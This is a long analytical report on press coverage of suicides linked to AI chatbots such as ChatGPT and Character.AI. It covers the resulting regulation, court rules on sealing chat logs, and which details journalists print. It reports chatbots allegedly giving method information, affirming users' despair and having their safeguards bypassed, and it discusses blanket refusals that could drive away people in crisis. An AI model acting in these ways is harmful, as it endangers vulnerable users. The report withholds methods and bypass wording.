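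The table lists the main events. Several concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The last column is a judgement based on timing and on what companies and officials said.

| Date | Event | Evidence that coverage contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to give information about their chatbots | Strong |
| 16 September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify at a Senate hearing | Strong |
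| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Moderate |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | Moderate |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces limits on users under 18 | Moderate |
| 30 April 2026 | A Senate committee approves the GUARD Act | Moderate |
| May 2026 | OpenAI adds an optional emergency contact | Weak |
| June 2026 | New York's legislature passes a ban on companion chatbots for minors | Weak |

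The FTC voted 3–0 for its inquiry, 16 days after the Raines sued OpenAI. Among other things, it asked the companies how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. Meador (2025) explained his vote in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*. He began with Adam Raine's death, citing a New York Times article about it. His only sources were six news articles, the family's complaint and a White House policy plan.

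Three of those six articles were about sexual or romantic conversations with children, so the deaths were not his only reason. The agency might have studied chatbots anyway. Schiff and Padilla (2025), in *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*, cite a Bloomberg report of 4 September that the agency was already planning a review focused on privacy. Coverage of the deaths probably did more to add suicide to the inquiry than to start it.

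Meador's statement also repeats details of the suicide method from the complaint, though he did not need them to justify a study. The FTC published the statement on its website, where it is still available.

The Senate hearing took place five days later. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) cited New York Times articles about Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine to support its opening warning. That week, Jarvis (2025) wrote in *Chatbots Are Hurting Kids. Here's What We Can Do* that Adam's death and similar stories had "shaken us all awake". But senators had also begun investigating Meta in August over its chatbots' "romantic" conversations with children. The hearing produced more publicity, but it counts as a gain only if the hearing led to something else.

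It may have led to the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the next month. The bill would keep minors off companion chatbots and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, bereaved parents watched the Judiciary Committee approve it unanimously. In a statement from his office, Blumenthal thanked them for their "leadership and bravery". His thanks are weak evidence that they changed any votes, though the parents had clearly helped keep attention on the bill.

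Congress had not turned any of this into law by August 2026. The House passed a child-safety package on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee approved four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

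States moved faster, and by June 2026 more than 35 had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. At least seven had enacted rules on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026). California's bill was introduced in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued but seven months before the Raines did. Coverage of Adam Raine's death therefore can't explain why legislators proposed it, though it may have helped the bill pass that September. New York's legislature passed its bill, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). By then legislators could copy other states' bills, so it is hard to trace any one bill to news about the deaths.

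Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs in December 2025 that the Online Safety Act did not cover all chatbots and that she was looking at how to change this. Samaritans welcomed her statement but asked which chatbots the law left out.

#### The companies' own changes

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published its plans for new safeguards, including parental controls, citing recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises as a reason for the timing. It introduced the parental controls about a month later. Altman also announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with users under 18, even in fiction, and that the company would alert parents or the authorities if a young user disclosed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI may have been responding to the lawsuit, or to the regulatory action it expected, as much as to the news coverage.

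Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Fortune (2025) connects the decision to several lawsuits, and the company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It announced the change a day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. Garcia's lawsuit had first drawn attention to the risks to its young users a year earlier, so the first wave of publicity evidently wasn't enough to prompt the change.

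In May 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Contact, a feature that lets users name someone the company may notify if its reviewers see a serious safety concern. OpenAI told Chatterjee that adoption was good but gave no figures. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called it a step in the right direction, but a small one, because a user can open another account without a contact.

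The effects of coverage are hard to separate from those of lawsuits because most of the stories are about lawsuits. Laura Reiley, a journalist, and her husband chose not to sue after their 29-year-old daughter's death. Reiley has instead told the story publicly and argued for regulation, which shows that a family can get attention without going to court. Nobody has traced a particular law or product change to her account.

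The changes could save many lives without anyone being able to tell. At the world average rate, 72,000 of ChatGPT's users would be expected to die by suicide each year. Safeguards that prevented one in a thousand of those deaths would save about 72 people a year, roughly the number of additional deaths if American youth suicides rose by 1% for a year. Neither effect would be visible in national statistics.

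### Why outsiders need to know

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Chatterjee, who counts 900 million users, calculates that this would now be about 1.35 million people a week. If ChatGPT gave dangerous replies to only 1% of them, it would put about 13,500 people at risk every week.

The estimate doesn't measure how often this happens. OpenAI decided what counted as an explicit sign and did the counting, and outsiders cannot check its work or see how ChatGPT replied. The estimate is also not evidence of wrongdoing, since a service that large will always have many suicidal users. A coalition letter described by EPIC (2026), a digital rights group, mentions the million users alongside the lawsuits and concludes that "a company with this record" should not write the rules. Using the figure this way gives other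 companies a reason not to publish their own.

American drug companies must report serious side effects to a federal agency. There appears to be no comparable national system for harm from general-purpose chatbots. From July 2027, California law will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but those counts won't show who came to harm.

News coverage has partly filled this gap. The OECD's incident monitor groups news articles into incidents, so a death that no journalist reports is unlikely to appear in it. This is a poor substitute for official reporting because journalists mostly hear about cases involving deaths, lawsuits or teenagers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson similarly told MLex that the policy debate mostly rests on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. He hopes his agency's study will provide better data. Such studies usually take about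 five years, but he expects to publish this one in 2027. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* covers a separate, wider investigation, which the agency confirmed in September 2026.

Families often find out what happened only by chance. Reiley did not know her daughter had confided in ChatGPT until months after the death, when a friend asked to look at the daughter's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation. OpenAI had the same record all along but had no duty to tell anyone about it.

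Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how much control a company has over such records. The company filed in October 2026 and offered its users' conversation histories for sale along with the app. It excluded minors' accounts after state attorneys general objected, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general still opposed the sale of adults' data before a court hearing set for 7 December. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that nobody outside the company knows whether Sewell Setzer's chats are still in its dataset, or whether it trained its models on them. Garcia's settlement in January left this unresolved.

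### Does coverage miss the earlier warning signs?

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in Techdirt in May 2026 that coverage focuses on the chatbot conversations and neglects what happened before them. In her account, the people in the current lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot. Adam Raine, for example, had reportedly sought help beforehand. She thinks journalists should ask why nobody noticed such signs, because suicide prevention depends on the answer.

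Miers is right about much of the coverage. Chung and colleagues found that almost none of the articles they coded acknowledged any other explanation for the harm. An article that leaves out the person's earlier difficulties also gives parents little idea what to look for in a child who never uses a chatbot.

But the chat log can contain the warning signs. Reiley's daughter had told her family that she was depressed, and she was seeing a therapist. She had told only ChatGPT that she was suicidal, so her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know. A journalist can't explain why nobody noticed without writing about the chatbot. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, her daughter would have confided in other people and might still be alive. Nobody can check that, but it raises the kind of question about missed warning signs that Miers wants journalists to ask.

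A user's earlier distress does not excuse a dangerous reply. Miers herself writes that companies should always assume people will talk to their chatbots about suicide, and that chatbots should neither encourage it nor provide methods. She therefore disagrees with the families less than it first seems, and mostly objects to making companies legally liable when those protections fail.

Reporting a person's earlier troubles is also difficult in practice, because much of what the public knows about them comes from the company that the family is suing, and a grieving family may take any mention of them as blame. A reporter can handle this by asking the family about other circumstances too. Miers's objection is a good reason to write fuller stories about these deaths but a weak reason to write fewer of them.

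### Could alarm cut people off from help?

Some critics think the coverage has created a moral panic. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares it to earlier panics about cyberbullying and social media, and says that people in a panic rarely consider whether a technology helps more people than it hurts. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also warns of moral panic and favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over outright bans.

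Many users say chatbots help them. Speaking of Suicide describes a survey of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general-purpose chatbot. About two-thirds said the chatbot had improved their mental health or wellbeing, seven people said it had not, and the rest were unsure. Members of a Samaritans panel with experience of suicide or self-harm said chatbots are private, always available, less judgemental than people, and better than nothing at night.

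These findings are weak evidence that chatbots are safe. People who stopped using a chatbot after a bad experience are less likely to answer a survey of users, and someone can feel understood by a chatbot that agrees with their despair. Samaritans also cites research in which common chatbots responded worse to questions of intermediate suicide risk than to those of very low or very high risk. The Jed Foundation cites a survey in which a third of teenagers who used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done.

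There is little sign that alarm has driven people away from chatbots. Chatterjee cites a 2026 study in which as many as one in five teenagers and young adults used them for mental health support, compared with 13% in the study that Miers and Yeh cite. The surveys may have asked different questions, but if a large share of users had stopped, the 2026 figure would probably have been lower. Some people may still have stopped using a chatbot that was helping them.

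The larger risk is that companies will respond to bad publicity by making their chatbots refuse to talk about suicide. Stacey Freedenthal, the therapist who writes Speaking of Suicide, worries that this encourages secrecy and can feel like rejection. A teenager who finally admits to suicidal thoughts and gets a refusal may not try again with a person. OpenAI's rule for users under 18 could have this effect, unless ChatGPT is very good at directing them to someone who will listen.

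Character.AI's restrictions carry a different danger. Samaritans warns that people who have become attached to a chatbot could be harmed psychologically if they suddenly lose it, and Character.AI gave its teenage users less than four weeks' notice. Reducing their daily time in stages was a sensible precaution. No study of how those teenagers fared seems to have appeared, though one would be useful to other companies and legislators considering similar bans.

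Miers and Yeh expect liability to make this worse. They argue that no company can prevent every suicide, so companies that fear lawsuits will end difficult conversations or push a crisis line at the first mention of distress. They point out that social media companies reacted to similar pressure by hiding posts about suicide, including some that could have reduced stigma.

The comparison with therapists suggests that liability need not have this result. Freedenthal reports that about 10% of Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the previous week, and she stresses that these deaths alone do not show that the professional did anything wrong. Families can sue a therapist for negligent care, yet therapists still treat suicidal patients, because the law requires reasonable care, not perfect results. Miers concedes that new legislation does not seem to have stopped Google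 and OpenAI from improving their chatbots so far.

Lawsuits may be a greater threat to small companies. In a comment on Miers's article, a reader asked how a chatbot company could be liable for declining to give advice. The reply, apparently from Miers, was that such a claim would probably fail but might get far enough to force a settlement. This risk is a reason to write clear legal standards for what a chatbot should do in a crisis, but it doesn't make coverage of the deaths a mistake.

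### Could companies use contagion as a shield?

A company that wanted less publicity could abuse the argument that publicity about suicide is dangerous, because the argument is partly true. An editor might drop a legitimate story about a product failure for fear of causing another death, although the guidelines recommend only that such stories be told carefully.

It is unclear whether any company has used contagion in this way. OpenAI reportedly complained that the excerpts the Raines published were selective, and it cited users' privacy as its reason for leaving chat details out of Trusted Contact notifications. Privacy is a legitimate concern, but it can also keep embarrassing records out of sight, and companies can invoke it without mentioning contagion.

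A company that denies its chatbot contributed to a death has good reason not to raise contagion in court, because doing so would emphasise how strongly words can affect someone who is suicidal. If it said that a few lines of the chatbot's replies might harm newspaper readers, the family's lawyers would ask what months of such replies had done to the person who received them.

Companies also have more direct ways to protect themselves that don't depend on keeping the deaths out of the news. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some key products. In California, OpenAI proposed a ballot initiative, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In March 2026, EPIC and its allies asked the company to withdraw it, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue.

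Miers cites contagion guidance against John Oliver's programme and also opposes greater liability, which suits the companies. That is no reason to reject her point about suicide methods. Requests to leave details out of a story are better judged by what they would remove. Omitting the method protects readers and hides little about the company's conduct, whereas omitting the fact that a chatbot carried on after a user disclosed a suicide plan mainly protects the company.

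Journalists can also investigate chatbots without covering a death. Torney told senators about tests in which adults posing as 14-year-olds told Meta's chatbot that they were suicidal or harming themselves. The chatbot gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five of these conversations. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and reported on them in August 2025. Such a story doesn't present a teenager who died for readers to identify with, though it still has to leave out any method the chatbot described.

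## How much of a chat log or court complaint does the public need to see?

Readers need to know what a chatbot did and what the user had told it beforehand. They seldom need the method it described, the place where the person died or the last messages. Reporters can usually leave those details out and still show how the product behaved, because most evidence of its behavior would not help a reader in crisis attempt suicide.

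### How a private conversation reaches the news

A relative often finds the chat log on a phone or laptop, sometimes months after the death, and it may be incomplete. One 17-year-old had deleted nearly all his ChatGPT conversations before he died, according to *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, which draws on the complaints. The family takes what it has to a lawyer, who chooses passages to quote in a complaint.

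A complaint becomes a public record when it is filed. The Raines' lawyers filed *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) electronically on 26 August 2025, and Tech Justice Law Project issued a press release dated the same day. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law began another release with links to online folders about three new complaints, so reporters didn't have to visit the court's website. US law generally protects accurate reports of court documents from libel claims, which makes a complaint safer to quote than a relative's account.

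Other publications reproduce material from court filings and public hearings. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, posted the order grouping the ChatGPT suits, along with the lawyers' motion requesting it, which summarises individual cases. The blog warned readers that such a motion is a partisan presentation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism illustrated its interview with Meetali Jain with a screenshot of a boy's conversation that had been an exhibit at a Senate hearing. It added a content warning and a helpline, but the article also quotes from the boy's final exchange.

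Scholars also reprint chat excerpts. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* acknowledges that lawyers picked the excerpts to support their case, then reprints many of them, including methods and last messages. A literary analysis of how chatbots flatter people needs to quote some flattery but can leave out how anyone died.

Anyone who repeats a detail from a court complaint can reasonably say that it was already public. Only the family's lawyers can keep a detail out of all later accounts, and they have to do it before they file.

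### Why complaints contain so much detail

A complaint has to allege facts that would make the defendant liable if they were true. The Raines make seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn users, and negligence. To support them, they had to describe what ChatGPT did and how that contributed to their son's death, because a general statement that it harmed him would not support any of the claims. In the four suits that rely on California's crime of aiding or encouraging suicide, the families also have to say what the aid or encouragement was.

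A complaint in California must state the facts behind a claim concisely, but it need not include the evidence. A lawyer can allege that a chatbot gave technical information about a suicide method without repeating that information. Lawyers presumably quote the logs because a transcript is more persuasive than a summary to judges, journalists and executives deciding whether to settle.

Readers can understand and debate some of the allegations without seeing any chat logs. In their motion, attached to the Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026), the lawyers blame ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human-like mannerisms, its tendency to affirm users' emotions and its constant availability.

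### What courts will keep secret

California's courts presume that their records are open. Under *Rule 2.550. Sealed records* (2026), a judge who wants to seal one must make five findings:

- an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access;
- that interest supports sealing the record;
- it would probably suffer if the record stayed open;
- the order is narrowly tailored;
- nothing less restrictive would work.

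Even then, the judge should seal only the pages or passages that need it. The official comment on the rule lists privacy as a possible overriding interest. It doesn't mention suicide contagion, but it leaves case law to determine which interests qualify, so a lawyer could argue that preventing contagion is one. There is no sign that anyone has done so in the chatbot cases.

Ordinary embarrassment or inconvenience may not be enough to justify sealing a court record. The California Court of Appeal (2025) describes a man who wanted to seal the record of a restraining order because it was hurting his job applications and attracting attention at airports. The trial judge refused because the man had not shown what the rules require.

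The two sides in a lawsuit can't seal a record simply by agreeing to. Under *Rule 2.551. Procedures for filing records under seal* (2025), the party that wants secrecy asks the judge, files a public version with the sensitive passages removed, and gives the court a complete version that stays sealed until the judge decides. If the judge refuses, the party can still keep the record out of the public file, and the clerk returns or deletes it, so the public may never read it.

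Any member of the public can ask a California court to unseal a record. In a Georgia defamation suit against OpenAI, a law clinic at New York University that was not a party asked the judge to open sealed parts of the file, and neither side objected. In *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), the judge found that nobody had shown a harm to privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest.

No court appears to have sealed a complaint about a chatbot-linked death, but OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal in November 2025. On 17 December, the company reported that his family wanted only a selected portion to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. No decision seems to have become public since. The coordination order may have delayed one, because it froze the grouped cases in February 2026 until they had a trial judge. Raine's family asked for more openness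 than OpenAI had, whereas reporting guidelines tend to be written as if families want privacy and the press wants detail.

Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, has gone furthest in deciding what to release. Her ruling of 3 December 2026 concerns the ChatGPT logs of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Canada. According to The Canadian Press (2026), OpenAI wanted all the logs sealed and cited Canadian privacy law, a police investigation and a US law on electronic communications. Corley was not persuaded, since neither the police nor the provincial government had asked for secrecy and OpenAI had not shown that the US law applied to ChatGPT. She ordered most of the material to be released on 8 December.

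Corley did let the parties redact advice on making weapons, as the plaintiffs had requested, and gave them 14 days to propose exact wording. The plaintiffs also wanted to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused, because a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

Her ruling doesn't bind the state court in San Francisco, and a mass shooting raises different fears from a suicide. But the same distinction would suit the suicide cases, with usable instructions kept out of public view and what the product did left in, even when it is unpleasant to read. The plaintiffs' request also shows that people can ask for redactions while suing a chatbot company. But Corley thought a blanket seal especially inappropriate because the media had already published so much of the material, which suggests that a detail reported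 early may be impossible to seal later.

### Is a chat log more like a suicide note or an inquest?

Reporting guidelines don't mention chat logs, so editors have to reason from the nearest things they do cover.

A chat log can resemble a suicide note because it may contain the words of someone in despair. Samaritans advises against quoting suicide notes or "similar messages", which must include a farewell typed to a chatbot. The evidence for this advice is weak, but the public loses very little if a farewell is left out, because the farewell reveals almost nothing about how the chatbot works.

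Most of a chat log is unlike a suicide note. People usually write a note for somebody to find, but a log can run to more than a thousand pages of homework, recipes and private worries that the user never expected anyone to read. That is a reason to give the log more privacy than a note. But the log also records the behavior of a commercial product that millions of other people may be using. It makes sense to treat the user's words much like a note and the chatbot's replies as evidence, unless a reply contains a method, approves of the death or says goodbye.

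An inquest, a coroner's public investigation into a death, is a better comparison. Samaritans accepts that coroners need explicit detail to do their job, but says much of it is unsuitable for a wider audience. The same is true of a court hearing a chatbot case. Samaritans also tells reporters to be wary of "triggers" that witnesses suggest at a hearing, and a complaint is largely an argument that the chatbot was such a trigger.

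A complaint gives only one side, so reporters should trust it less than evidence from an inquest, where a neutral coroner hears from everyone involved. But they also have more reason to report what a complaint alleges. An inquest in England and Wales can't decide who is legally liable, and a newspaper that leaves out the method usually hides nobody's wrongdoing. In a chatbot suit, the alleged wrongdoing can be that the chatbot provided information about a method, and a reporter who doesn't mention this at all leaves out the most serious accusation.

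Journalists' organisations have given little guidance on how much of a chat log or complaint to publish. The Radio Television Digital News Association asks newsrooms to weigh truth and accuracy against accountability for the consequences, but doesn't explain how to do that with these documents. In November 2025 the Association of Health Care Journalists published ideas for stories about chatbots and mental health. It suggested asking law professors whether the families' claims are sound, asking companies how their new safeguards work, and talking to people who find chatbots helpful, but it gave no advice on quoting a log. No news outlet appears to have published a policy on these stories. Samaritans does give journalists free advice on particular stories, including breaking news.

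### Which details are worth printing?

The ratings below are judgements. They combine the research on each feature with what a reader would need to assess the company's conduct.

| Detail | Value as evidence about the company | Likely risk to readers | Safest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the chatbot gave information about a method | High | Low to moderate | Report it as an allegation |
| The information itself | High for a court, low for most readers | High, especially if unfamiliar | Leave it out and ask an expert how serious it was |
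| The place of death | Usually none | High for a known public site, low for a private home | Leave it out |
| The person's last messages | Low | Moderate, on weak evidence | Leave out the contents |
| The chatbot's last replies | High | Moderate, untested | Summarise what they did or failed to do |
| That a safeguard failed | High | Low | Report it |
| How the user got past it | Moderate | High if others could repeat it | Say only how easy it was |
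| The person's other difficulties | Moderate to high | Low if brief | Include them, with the source |
| The company's response | High | Low | Include it near the top |

**Information about a method** is the easiest to handle, because a reporter can describe the allegation without repeating the information. The health journalists' article mentions the claim that ChatGPT advised a teenager on methods without naming any of them, and the claim is still clear. Readers can't judge from such a sentence how bad the advice was, but a doctor or suicide researcher could read the exchange and say whether it went beyond common knowledge. The reporter can also check whether the product still behaves that way and say so if it doesn't, to make a distressed reader less likely to try the same question.

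It is harder to decide how much to publish about **failed safeguards**. A company has more to explain if one message got past a safeguard than if it took weeks of skilled effort. Reporters can describe how much effort it took without giving the wording used. The Canadian Press' report of Corley's ruling includes a sentence on how the user could get round ChatGPT's safeguards. Readers didn't need that sentence to understand her decision.

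The chatbot's last replies may be the strongest evidence in a case. If the chatbot didn't urge the person to stop or to contact someone, a reporter can say so without printing the replies.

Families may fear that mentioning a person's other difficulties helps the company, and it can. OpenAI's argument about what caused Adam Raine's death relies on his earlier risk factors, which the company says he described to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). But if he did, his messages gave plenty of warning about him, which supports the family's case about what the chatbot should have done. A story that omits those messages is less fair to both the company and the family.

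### A worked example

Suppose that a 19-year-old student has died and his parents are suing Larkwell, an imaginary chatbot company. In the first draft of a news story, the headline states that the chatbot killed him. The opening sentence gives the method and the place. The draft then quotes the chatbot's technical answers, the wording that got past its safeguards and the last messages on both sides. It describes him as a cheerful young man who had no troubles before he downloaded the app. The company's denial is in the final paragraph, and the draft lists no helpline.

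A safer version could have the headline "Parents sue chatbot company over son's death" and read:

> *Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the US and Canada, at any hour.* The parents of a 19-year-old student who died by suicide have sued Larkwell, alleging that its chatbot put him in greater danger in the months before his death. They say he told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts on nine days. It gave him a crisis number on six of them, according to a copy of the chat log, but never ended the conversation or pressed him to contact someone he trusted. His parents also allege that a safeguard failed and that the chatbot answered questions about a method in technical detail. A psychiatrist who read those answers for this newspaper called them dangerous. Larkwell denies that its product caused the death. It says he was unwell long before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot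 no longer answers such questions. His parents say he had been in treatment for depression and was struggling at university. No court has tested either account.

The headline no longer presents the cause as fact, and it avoids the word "suicide" without hiding that someone died. "Put their son in greater danger" is still a serious accusation, but it allows for other causes. The wording is also closer to California's "substantial factor" test, which the parents would generally have to meet.

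This version omits the method and the place but keeps the allegation about technical answers, and the psychiatrist's opinion gives readers some idea of how serious those answers were. The phrase "a safeguard failed" replaces the wording that defeated the safeguard. If it mattered to the case how easily this was done, the reporter could add that it took a single message.

The revised draft gives numbers instead of quoting the messages. Readers can see a pattern in the nine disclosures and six referrals that a few dramatic lines would not show. Including the referrals, which the first draft left out, is also fairer to Larkwell. The most important fact for readers about the final exchange is that the chatbot did not press him to contact someone.

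The reporter asked the parents about his other difficulties instead of relying on the company's account. The denial now appears earlier, so people who stop reading halfway will probably see it. The helpline comes before anything distressing. Larkwell's statement that the chatbot no longer answers such questions gives readers less reason to try asking them, though the reporter should test the claim before printing it.

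The safer version is duller and tells readers less about what those months were like for him. The reporter could make up for some of this by describing the change his parents want and why.

### Does paraphrase protect the company?

Paraphrasing a chat log instead of quoting it weakens the case against the company to some extent. Readers can't check what a phrase like "technical detail" means, and the company can say that the reporter or the family's lawyers exaggerated. A verbatim reply is much harder to explain away, and legislators are more likely to remember it than a summary. The company also holds the complete record, so it can dispute any paraphrase while the public has nothing to compare it with.

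Reporters can quote some of a chat log directly, such as a short reply that discouraged someone from confiding in a parent, if the quote contains no method and doesn't approve of suicide. Samaritans calls verbatim quotes from online sources problematic, but it is mainly worried about speculation and emotional tributes, which are less of a concern with an authenticated log.

The other answer is that people with the power to act can read the full record even if newspapers don't print it. Courts already handle ChatGPT logs this way. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give its opponents in a copyright dispute 20 million logs with users' identities removed, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI had compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. A protective order forbids the recipients to disclose the material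 without permission. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that the newspapers suing OpenAI told the court their lawyers and experts had worked under those rules for two years without giving any cause for concern.

A company's opponents in court can examine its records closely without publishing them, but this doesn't get the facts to the public. People bound by a protective order can't describe what they read, and California's presumption that court records are public doesn't cover material from the evidence-gathering stage unless it later helps decide the case. Many cases settle before then, as Megan Garcia's did. Regulators can publish findings but may take years, and independent researchers generally have no right to see the logs.

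Confidential access is a good substitute for publication only if someone who has read the whole record reports on it in public, such as a judge in a ruling, a regulator or an expert witness. Until then, a newspaper can tell readers how much of the log its reporter saw and who chose that portion. It can also ask the court to unseal the transcripts with any method information removed. The Raines would probably support much of that request, since they wanted only part of their son's transcripts to stay sealed.
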